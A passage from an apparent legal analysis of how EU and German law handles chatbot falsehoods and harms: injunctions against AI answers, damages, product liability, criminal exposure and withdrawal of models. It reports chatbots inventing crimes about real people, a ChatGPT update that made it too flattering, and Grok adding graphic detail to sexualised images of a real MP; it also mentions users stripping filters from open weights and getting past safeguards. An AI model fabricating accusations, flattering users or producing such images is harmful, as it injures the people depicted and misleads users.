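Claimants attach screenshots and ask the court to ban the content "as happened" in them. Google argued in both Munich and Berlin that such requests were too vague. In Munich it wanted the publishers to specify the search terms and the underlying information, and in Berlin it wanted the perfume company to include the links and linked pages. Both courts disagreed. The Berlin court explained that the links would be necessary only if the company wanted to stop Google from processing particular search results.

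The three successful claimants obtained bans of different breadth:

| Case | What the order forbids |
|---|---|
| Publishers against Google | Eight accusations against the parent company and seven against the subsidiary, summarised by the court and tied to the attached overviews |
| Campact against xAI | The underlined parts of one quoted post |
| GEMA against OpenAI | Copies of nine lyrics, in whole or in part, and altered versions in ChatGPT's answers |

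German courts generally read an injunction as also covering altered versions of the banned act that keep its core. If a court banned the claim that a surgeon lost her licence for fraud, a chatbot's answer that the authorities struck her off after she cheated her patients would probably breach the order. An answer that patients complain about long waiting times would not.

Google's overviews indicate which texts might count as a breach. The text of 10 February resembled the earlier ones in its main points, so a similar text today would probably be a breach. A later version warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, and this would be allowed.

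It is less clear whether the order covers an overview stating that "some customers" feel they subscribed without knowing it. That wording attributes the accusation to others but leaves readers with much the same impression. The order also refers specifically to AI Overviews in Google Search, so if the Gemini app repeated the accusation, Google could argue that the publishers needed a new injunction.

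#### When a new wording is not enough

Google told the Munich court that its system had since revised the text. The court held that this did not remove the risk of repetition. Under German law, a company can normally remove that risk only by signing a promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty, and Google had not done so. Google also could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

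The model's unpredictability therefore worked against the operator. This would help the surgeon, because if she can document one false answer, she would not have to show that the chatbot still gives it.

The Munich court did not discuss the DSA's ban on general monitoring or apply the limit from the Facebook case, under which a host need not independently assess each equivalent post. Both omissions are consistent with treating the overview as Google's own text. In practice, Google has to control what appears in its overviews about two companies, which is a much smaller task than checking everything on the web.

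#### What a breach costs

The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach of the Munich injunction. The court can order up to six months' detention for members of Google's management instead of a fine, or if Google does not pay one. Any fine goes to the state rather than to the publishers.

A fine requires at least negligence. A company that did nothing after the order would have no excuse if the accusation reappeared, but one that had added a filter, tested it with many different questions and missed only an unusual wording would have a reasonable defence.

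It is also unclear how to count breaches. If 1,000 people received the same banned accusation, a separate maximum fine for each would come to €250 million. German courts can treat closely connected acts as a single breach, which would be fairer if all 1,000 answers resulted from the same mistake than if the company had ignored a complaint it received after the first ten.

OpenAI may find the order against it especially difficult to follow. The Munich court accepted that researchers have no complete method for preventing a model from reproducing memorised text, but it gave OpenAI no transition period. GEMA can enforce the main bans before the appeal ends if it provides security of €200,000 for each.

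OpenAI can filter ChatGPT's answers by comparing them with the nine lyrics. This would catch most copies in the answers, but it would not remove the copies that the court found inside the models.

The person who obtained the injunction must also discover and prove a breach. The publishers can search Google themselves and save what they see, but the surgeon would depend on screenshots from patients or on her own tests. The GEMA judgment suggests that courts will accept such tests if the questions are simple and do not already contain the accusation.

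## Damages and criminal responsibility

An injunction can stop an operator from repeating a false accusation against a surgeon, but she has to sue for damages to recover the income she has already lost because patients left. She can base a claim on the DSA, national law, the GDPR or, for some kinds of harm, the EU's new product liability rules. If an answer breaks criminal law, a prosecutor may also act against the people or companies behind the chatbot.

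### Compensation for a broken DSA duty

Article 54 of the DSA lets users of an intermediary service seek compensation for loss they suffer because the company broke its DSA duties. The claimant has to identify the duty, show that the company broke it and prove that the breach caused the loss. Showing that the content was illegal is not enough. National law governs the rest, including the amount of compensation.

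Suppose a public custom GPT describes the surgeon as a fraudster. She reports it on 1 March, and the company ignores her report until 1 June. If a diligent company would have removed the text within a week, the breach caused her to lose the patients who read it after 8 March. Article 54 does not cover patients she lost in February, because the company had not yet broken any duty to her.

A person who suffers a loss because of what ChatGPT writes about her may not be able to claim compensation under Article 54 of the DSA, because it protects only "recipients of the service", meaning users. Even if she has a ChatGPT account, she suffered the loss as the subject of the text, not as a user. In Germany she could try a general civil law rule that allows damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect individuals, but it is unsettled which DSA duties count as such a law.

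Claims based on the special duties of the largest services face the further difficulty of proving causation. A patient who followed bad advice could argue that OpenAI had assessed health risks carelessly, but he would have to show that a better assessment would have changed the answer he received.

A Dutch case against X may show what courts will count as loss under Article 54 of the DSA. According to SpaceX, which bought Grok's developer xAI in February 2026 and now also owns X, the foundation SOMI sued in August 2024 on behalf of about 7.8 million Dutch users. SOMI alleges that X failed to moderate hate speech and obstructed research, in breach of the GDPR, the DSA or both. For hate speech it wants a symbolic €1 for each affected user, so that claim is worth at most about €7.8 million. The case concerns users' posts, but a ruling on loss would also matter to chatbot companies.

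### Harm to reputation and privacy

National law is the most obvious basis for the surgeon's claim, because it protects reputation directly and does not require her to be a user of the service. She can sue the operator, and possibly a separate model developer if its own conduct contributed to the falsehood. The DSA's liability exemption probably does not protect a company whose model generated the false accusation.

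She must prove different things in different countries. In Ireland, a defamatory statement to one other person is enough, and she does not have to prove financial loss. In Germany, she can obtain an injunction without showing fault, but damages require at least negligence. German courts award money for non-material harm, such as humiliation, only if the violation is serious and nothing else would adequately make up for it. A false claim that one patient read and nobody believed might not qualify.

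Negligence is the main dispute when nobody has reported the answer. The operator can argue that it could not foresee this accusation against this surgeon. She can reply that AI companies have known for years that their models invent crimes and could have guarded against this. Her argument is stronger if the operator had tested for such errors and released the product without a safeguard. It becomes much stronger once she has reported the accusation and the chatbot repeats it.

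Under the EU's jurisdiction rules, a person claiming for defamation or breach of privacy can usually sue a defendant based in a member state for her whole loss in the country where her professional and private life is centred. But the EU regulation that determines which country's law applies to most civil wrongs excludes these claims, so the court has to use its own national rules to choose the applicable law.

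The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants in some of these cases. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output. Claimants could also have asked for evidence, but only about systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which would have excluded most general chatbots. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. The surgeon therefore has to rely on national rules of evidence.

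#### Fake images that nobody believes

A British case shows how a company may defend itself against a privacy claim. The MP Jess Asato sued xAI, now SpaceXSI, after users generated sexualised images of her with Grok. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) summarises the defence, dated 29 October. The company argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the images it left online as fictitious, so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It had removed others that broke its terms, including a video showing her being chloroformed.

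UK courts will decide the case under UK law, but a company could make the same argument in the EU. It has some force against a claim about false information, because an obviously fictitious picture may not mislead anyone. It is much weaker against a claim about dignity, because a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. The argument does not apply to the surgeon's case, because the statement that she lost her licence is plausible and harms her for that reason.

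SpaceXSI also argues that it did not breach data protection law because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from its own account. If so, the users' prompts determined only part of each image's content.

### False personal data

The GDPR gives the surgeon a claim that does not depend on defamation law. She can sue the controller, which for a chatbot's answers is probably the operator. Personal data must be accurate, so she can demand that the controller correct or erase a false statement about her. Under Article 82, she can also claim compensation for financial and non-material loss.

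The Court of Justice has set three conditions for damages under the GDPR: a breach of the regulation, actual damage, and a causal link between them. The damage does not have to be serious, but the claimant must prove it. Fault is easier to establish than under German defamation law, because the court presumes fault unless the company proves it was not responsible in any way. If several companies are jointly involved and responsible, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

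A general warning that chatbots make mistakes is unlikely to be enough. The European data protection authorities' ChatGPT taskforce wrote in 2024 that such transparency helps users but does not satisfy the accuracy requirement.

Compensation can be small. In a 2024 case about phone numbers that outsiders had copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted loss of control over personal data as damage and suggested about €100. The surgeon could expect more because an invented conviction is more harmful than a leaked phone number, but compensation under Article 82 is not meant to punish the company.

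Small individual claims could add up to a large liability if brought collectively. A second Dutch foundation, SDBN, is suing companies in X's group over advertising in mobile apps. SpaceX reports that the foundation claims to represent 11 million people and seeks between €250 and €2,500 for each. At the lower figure, the total would be €2.75 billion. In February 2026, however, the Amsterdam court declined to let the case proceed as a class action. Victims of chatbot falsehoods may find it even harder to sue collectively, because the falsehood differs in each case.

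#### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

The best-known European complaint about a false answer concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

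The Austrian privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

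The authority does not seem to have published a decision on the complaint. Even if it upheld the complaint, Holmen would have to go to court and prove damage to get compensation under Article 82, because a data protection authority can order corrections and impose fines but cannot award it. Proving damage could be difficult if he was the only person who had seen the answer, although a well-founded fear that others might read it can count as damage.

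The demand to correct the model is also harder to enforce than the demand to stop it from giving the answer. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI had offered to block information about the person but said it could not correct the date.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces, which still governs older products, did not mention software. The new directive expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity.

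OpenAI would be the manufacturer of ChatGPT. If a bank puts its own name on a chatbot built on a rented model, the bank can be liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. The model's developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model is defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Any injured person can claim, whether or not they are a customer.

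#### Which harm counts

The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, but not distress without a medical condition. A teenager who develops a diagnosed eating disorder after months of harmful advice from a chatbot could therefore have a claim, although proving the cause would be difficult. The directive also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and loss of data, except data used for professional purposes.

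Harm to reputation is not on the list. Under the recitals, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability either. The directive deals with product safety, and the legislators left these harms to other laws. If the false accusation caused the surgeon to develop medically diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for the illness and the income she lost because of it, but not for the loss of patients who simply stopped trusting her.

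#### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and how any ability to learn after release affects it. A manufacturer that keeps control of the product through updates remains responsible for its safety after release.

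The hardest question is whether a language model's answer is part of the product or only information. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from what counts as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice also held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper, published in Austria, had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

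AI companies will probably cite that ruling, but a chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software generates the advice. A newspaper still works properly when a columnist makes a mistake, whereas software designed to answer questions has failed if it recommends a dangerous dose to a patient. This is the better interpretation, especially for an app sold for medical use, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot's answer.

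A warning such as "check important information" affects what users can expect, but under the recitals it does not by itself make a defective product safe. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product. Member states may restrict this defence. Companies have known for years that chatbots invent answers, so the defence would seldom apply to that general problem.

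#### Evidence and presumptions

The victim still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. A patient with a screenshot and a hospital report could ask for the results of OpenAI's tests on questions about medicines.

The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it has to produce;
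- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury.

If a defect is established and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the victim may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

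#### When the new rules start to apply

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. Victims' claims depend on their own country's law, because nobody can rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

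It is also unclear when a constantly updated chatbot is "placed on the market". A model first released in January 2027 is clearly covered. For an existing chatbot, the recitals treat a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, as a new release. Replacing the underlying model could qualify, but a minor correction probably would not. Two patients who receive the same wrong answer a few months apart could therefore have different rights.

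### Criminal responsibility

In a criminal case, prosecutors usually have to prove both that a chatbot produced illegal material and that someone acted intentionally or, for some offences, negligently.

#### Providers under German law

In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined when a provider could be punished under German law after a user generates child sexual abuse material. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assessed invented scenarios, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a common view.

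They concluded that the user is normally the main offender and that the person responsible for the model can be an accomplice. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the accomplice would be the company's legal representative or an independent developer. For this offence, prosecutors must prove at least conditional intent, which means that the person recognised the risk and accepted it. Negligence is not enough.

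A provider's criminal liability can therefore depend on its safeguards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider a provider unlikely to be an accomplice if up-to-date protection has reduced the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated protection may indicate that the provider accepted the risk. Safeguards for a downloadable model must be adequate when the user downloads it, while those for an online service must be adequate at every request, because the provider can still update the system or shut it down.

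If another company modifies a model, responsibility mainly shifts to whoever changed it last. The study applies the DSA's hosting exemption to stored illegal images without examining whether the user "provided" them in the sense of Article 6. A provider that knowingly sells such images as part of its users' data could itself become a main offender.

A ban in the terms of use gives no protection from prosecution. The study even suggests that it could serve as evidence that the provider foresaw and accepted the risk. But it is weak evidence that the provider accepted the risk, because forbidding something does not imply accepting it. A ban that the provider never tried to enforce would be better evidence.

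The risk assessments that the DSA and the AI Act require could have a similar effect, because a prosecutor may use them to show that managers knew about a danger. But a company that avoids testing to stay ignorant breaks other duties, and experienced developers could hardly claim that they had never thought of such misuse. The safest course is therefore to test the system and act on the results.

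The conclusions come from legal analysis, not court decisions, and concern realistic abuse images. They do not transfer directly to false accusations. Defamation also normally requires intent, and when a model generates a false accusation, nobody at the company has chosen or seen the words.

#### The French inquiry into X and Grok

French criminal law can punish companies as well as individuals, so the Paris prosecutor's investigation can target both. On 3 February 2026, French police and Europol searched X's Paris office. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), citing Deutsche Welle, reports that the inquiry covers sexualised deepfakes of women and children, Holocaust denial by Grok, and claims that X boosted far-right content. The Jerusalem Post also lists alleged fraudulent data extraction.

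Musk ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor's office announced on 7 May that investigating judges had taken charge of the case. The office asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. If they do not appear when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

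Judges place a suspect under formal investigation when they see serious or consistent evidence against that person. They can later drop the case or send it to trial. They had apparently not taken this step against Musk by late August, because Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a forthcoming book.

The allegations about Grok raise two legal problems. For images that users requested, prosecutors would have to show that a company or manager knowingly helped those users. Grok's Holocaust denial appeared on X itself, so publication is easier to prove than it would be for a private chat, but prosecutors must still attribute the words to someone with the necessary intent. The inquiry also covers X's algorithms and use of data, so a conviction might not settle either problem.

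### What contracts can shift

Operators use contracts to pass these risks on to users. Edwards and colleagues, cited by Pandit and colleagues, analysed 13 AI providers and found that the terms put the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content on the user. They argue that providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries.

xAI has gone further and taken a user to court. In July 2026 it sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material. The French site Developpez.com, in *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, interprets the lawsuit as an attempt to make users alone responsible. Both can be at fault, however. A user who deliberately got past a safeguard does not excuse a company that knew the safeguard was inadequate.

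Contracts between companies often contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose a court orders a bank to pay a surgeon €10,000 because the bank's chatbot defamed her. If the model developer has promised to cover such claims up to €4,000, the bank can recover that amount from the developer and must bear the remaining €6,000 itself. The surgeon is still entitled to the full €10,000 from the bank, but the indemnity does not normally give her a claim against the developer.

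A contract also cannot reduce the rights of someone who never agreed to it, such as the surgeon. Its terms may not bind even the patient, because EU consumer law makes unfair terms non-binding, and its list of potentially unfair terms includes those that exclude liability for death or personal injury. The new Product Liability Directive expressly forbids manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. Pandit and colleagues consider it unfair to make users responsible for a model's output when those users have no control over the model or information about how it works.

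### The sum in SpaceX's filing

SpaceX's accounts do not support the figure that press reports have given for Grok's legal risks. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that SpaceX, in documents for its stock market launch, had estimated these risks at more than €460 million. The figure appears to be a conversion of the $530 million that SpaceX had set aside at the end of 2025 for litigation losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate.

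That sum covers litigation across the whole company, and SpaceX does not state how much of it, if any, concerns Grok. One patent case against Twitter had already led to an award of $105 million plus $67 million in interest, which would be almost a third of the total if SpaceX had set aside the full amount. The Grok image lawsuits began only in January 2026. SpaceX could have included some expected losses from images made in late December, but nothing in the filing indicates that it did.

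The later figures also suggest that Grok was not the main reason. SpaceX reduced the sum to $399 million by the end of March, even though people had sued over Grok's images in the meantime. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports a further fall in August.

The accounts do not show that Grok's legal risks are small either. SpaceX said it could not estimate possible losses in other matters, and a company does not set money aside for a loss it cannot estimate. The filing also predates November, when Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*.

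### Two answers, five kinds of claim

Suppose a chatbot released in January 2027 tells a patient to take a weekly tablet every day. He follows the advice, spends a week in hospital and loses €8,000 in income. The same chatbot tells another patient that their surgeon lost her licence for fraud, and the patient cancels the operation. Both countries involved have put the new product liability rules into national law.

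| Legal basis | Wrong dose | False accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 54 | Weak | Very weak |
| National civil law | Possible if the company was negligent | Strong, especially after a report |
| GDPR | Probably none | Strong, but the sum may be small |
| Product liability | Strongest | Only for a diagnosed illness |
| Criminal law | Possible for negligent injury | Unlikely |

The patient who took the tablets can invoke Article 54 because he is a user, but a single wrong answer does not breach a DSA duty. The GDPR is unlikely to help, because a general statement about a medicine is not information about him. In an ordinary negligence claim, he would have to show that the company should have tested for such errors or instructed the model to refer users to the package leaflet.

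If a user is harmed by following a language model's advice, he does not have to prove fault under product liability law. He needs the conversation, his medical records and evidence that he followed the advice. The company will argue that the answer was only information and that he should have read the leaflet. If the court rejects the first argument but finds him one-quarter to blame for not reading the leaflet, it could reduce his €8,000 claim for lost income to €6,000. He could also seek money for pain if national law allows it.

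German law punishes negligent bodily injury, so a prosecutor could consider that charge. Besides the wrong answer, the prosecutor would need to find a person who broke a duty of care, such as a manager who saw repeated dosage errors in tests and released the chatbot anyway.

If a chatbot accuses a surgeon who does not use it, she probably cannot claim damages under Article 54 of the Digital Services Act, which gives that right to recipients of the service. Product liability would cover diagnosed depression but not losses from a cancelled operation. Criminal defamation would require intent, and the company did not know about the chatbot's answer. A prosecutor would have a better case if she reported the answer and a manager knowingly let the chatbot keep making the accusation.

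The surgeon's best course is to combine defamation and data protection claims in one lawsuit, although she cannot recover the same loss twice. If the cancelled operation would have earned her €3,000 after costs, the patient's testimony and a screenshot could prove that loss. She could also ask for compensation for her distress. Other patients may have read the same accusation and chosen another surgeon, but she cannot recover those losses without evidence of them.

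## How a model or feature can be taken off the market

Damages may compensate the surgeon for a chatbot's false accusation, but withdrawing the chatbot or one of its features requires a separate decision. In some cases a court, a data protection authority, the Commission or a national AI regulator can order the withdrawal. Companies also withdraw chatbots or features without an order, usually under public pressure.

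### From one topic to the whole model

The table runs from the narrowest measure to the most drastic. "Weights" are the numerical values that a model learns in training.

| Measure | What users lose | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block a topic | Lawful answers on the same subject | The same content under a different wording |
| Disable a feature, such as photo editing | Every use of that feature | The model's ability, which another product may still offer |
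| Block a country | The whole service there | Access through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location |
| Retire a model version | Products and routines built on it | The same fault in its successor |
| Delete the weights | Everything the model could do | Copies outside the company |

An operator can take the first three steps quickly because it controls the product. A developer that runs the model itself can also retire a version quickly. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version within days. A bank that rents a model can switch off its own chatbot, but only the developer can delete the model.

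Deleting a model is hard to justify because many lawful products usually rely on the same weights. But the European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that they could order a company to erase a model it had developed by using personal data unlawfully.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Some developers publish their model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer can later remove the file from its website and end the licence, but it cannot delete or disable copies that others have downloaded. Users can also remove the filters and retrain the model to refuse less.

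In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a copy online. Meta's takedown requests could remove links, but not the copies people had already saved.

After an open model is published, authorities can still act against websites that distribute it and companies that build services on it. This makes the model harder to find and use, especially for people who want a ready-made app. But the most effective time to prevent misuse is before the developer publishes the model.

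### Suspension under the DSA

The DSA allows temporary suspension of a service as a last resort. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the main conditions in Article 51(3), and Article 82 adds a route for the Commission. For a very large service based in Ireland, such as X, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The Commission uses up its own powers, but the breach continues and causes serious harm that no other EU or national power can prevent.
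2. The Commission gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment, then asks the Irish coordinator to act.
3. The coordinator requires the company's management to adopt an action plan and carry it out.
4. If the harm continues and the breach involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, the coordinator asks a judge to restrict access.

The restriction lasts four weeks. The judge can let the coordinator extend it, but only if the company has still not fixed the problem and the block does not unduly restrict access to lawful information.

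The crime requirement excludes the surgeon's case, because a false accusation of fraud does not threaten her life or safety. Child sexual abuse material can meet the requirement, because Recital 56, which explains when hosting services must alert the police, gives child sexual abuse offences as an example of crimes that threaten life or safety. It is less clear whether sexual deepfakes of adults would qualify.

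The judge must restrict access to the service concerned, or to the company's whole website or app if nothing narrower is technically feasible. A block aimed at a chatbot inside a social network could therefore also cut people off from millions of ordinary posts. If a chatbot is not an intermediary service, the DSA provides no power to suspend it.

Bennett (2026) reports in *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't* that no regulator had used the DSA's blocking powers by 12 January 2026. The first condition was still far from met for Grok in early December because the Commission had not finished its DSA investigation. Bennett, who used to work for the British regulator Ofcom, expected courts to be sceptical of a block on X. The EU's Court of Justice requires blocking measures to be "strictly targeted" so that people can still reach lawful information. He also noted that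 users could get round a block with a VPN, and that X might be blocked in only some member states.

Bennett thinks the Commission's power to order interim measures under Article 70 may include blocking access. This seems doubtful, because legislators required a judge's order and a serious crime for blocking under Article 51(3), and this reading would let the Commission avoid both safeguards. Interim measures are better suited to making a company turn off one feature.

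The threat of such an order has already led one company to withdraw a feature. In April 2024 the Commission said it intended to suspend a programme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme in the EU two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring the programme back.

### Bans by data protection authorities

Data protection authorities can act much faster because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them limit or ban a company's use of personal data without going to a judge or proving a crime. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so a ban on processing their data is in effect a ban on the service.

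#### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, after OpenAI had published more information about how it used data, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

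The order led to changes within a month that an ordinary investigation would probably have taken much longer to achieve. But it did not stop ChatGPT from making up facts about people, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen's later complaint shows.

Italy's data protection authority could not easily repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI today. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so each national authority could act on its own. Since 2024 an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, which makes the Irish data protection authority the lead regulator. In urgent cases, another national authority can still impose a measure in its own country for up to three months.

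#### DeepSeek and the app stores

In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

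OpenAI had negotiated its return to Italy within four weeks, but DeepSeek said it had nothing to negotiate. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so people in Italy could still use them on their own computers or through other companies.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA, because the app sent users' data to China. This was a clever way to use the DSA against an uncooperative company, but it left the app stores to decide whether to remove the app.

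In October 2025, the Italian authority also used its power against Clothoff, a "nudifier" app that creates fake nude photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes an Irish inquiry into Grok, which covers whether X had a legal basis for processing people's data and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. The Irish authority could impose a ban when the inquiry ends. It had already gone to court in August 2024 to stop X from training Grok on certain public posts by Europeans, and X agreed to stop using them.

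### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

The AI Act's enforcement system comes from product safety law. Withdrawal stops a company from supplying an AI system to new customers. Recall also covers systems that customers already have, and can mean disabling them. The difference matters a great deal for downloaded software but little for an online chatbot, because the chatbot's operator can cut everyone off at once.

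National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems. If a system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. In cases about prohibited practices, the other member states and the Commission have 30 days to object to the measure. If none of them objects, the other member states take similar measures.

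The largest chatbots now come under the Commission's AI Office instead. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the office alone supervises two groups of AI systems:

- those whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions;
- those that are, or are built into, a designated very large platform or search engine.

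The office's powers cover both ChatGPT and Grok. It can inspect premises, demand explanations of a system, accept binding commitments and order withdrawal or recall. Before ordering a withdrawal, it must notify the authority of any country whose market would be affected. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will.

Under recital 32, the Commission can use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. This protects companies from investigations whose purpose keeps changing, but it could force officials to collect the same documents twice while a dangerous feature stays online.

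A separate provision, Article 93 of the EU AI Act, covers general-purpose models rather than the products built on them. It lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these powers is well suited to one false accusation. A regulator would need evidence of wider danger before it could reasonably remove a chatbot that millions of people use. It has a much stronger case against a system that breaks an outright prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has contained a prohibition written with Grok in mind.

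### The ban on nudification tools

The new prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without their explicit consent. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, whether or not it depicts a real child.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, as a nudifier app is. The provider of a general tool also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can obtain it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including simple ways of getting round them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

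Recital 12 explains where the limits lie. The table applies it to some typical requests.

| Request | Does the ban cover the result? |
|---|---|
| Remove a colleague's clothes in a photograph so that she appears naked | Yes |
| Put her in an ordinary bikini | No, unless the image shows sexually explicit activity |
| Draw her naked as an obvious cartoon | No |
| Brighten an existing nude photograph | No |
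| Create a realistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes |
| Write a sexual story about her | Probably not, because the ban lists images, video, audio and similar material |

The bikini exception matters because the Grok scandal began with requests for bikini images, and the ban would not have covered many of the resulting images.

The ban also applies to "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, if they use it to make such material. But the AI Act does not count private, non-professional users as deployers, so a teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate does not breach the Act. The app's provider may breach it, and national criminal law can still apply to the teenager.

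Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. The regulation has no approval procedure in which providers prove that their systems meet the standard, although Euronews wrote that all providers "must prove" this by 2 December.

#### Criticism from both sides

Before legislators settled the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. It argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when somebody else misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final text largely follows this view. It requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures, and under recital 12, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system.

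In their October audit, Shultz and colleagues called for the ban to be widened to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which place a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudifier. They also proposed requiring app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The second proposal is more practical for dealing with small offshore apps, because their anonymous owners are unlikely to pay a fine but need a way to collect money.

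In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, calls the measure an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for apps built for this purpose, but whether the ban covers a general chatbot depends on what safeguards regulators and courts accept as adequate.

Vergnolle asks whether new rules are the best answer when authorities could enforce the existing ones more vigorously. She has a point about Grok, but the new ban also applies to services too small to fall under the DSA's risk duties, such as a nudifier with a thousand users.

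Enforcement is also least certain for small apps. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes a national regulator, who said in June that the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined". The final regulation specifies who supervises the largest chatbots, but national authorities remain responsible for most stand-alone nudifiers.

### The Dutch order against Grok

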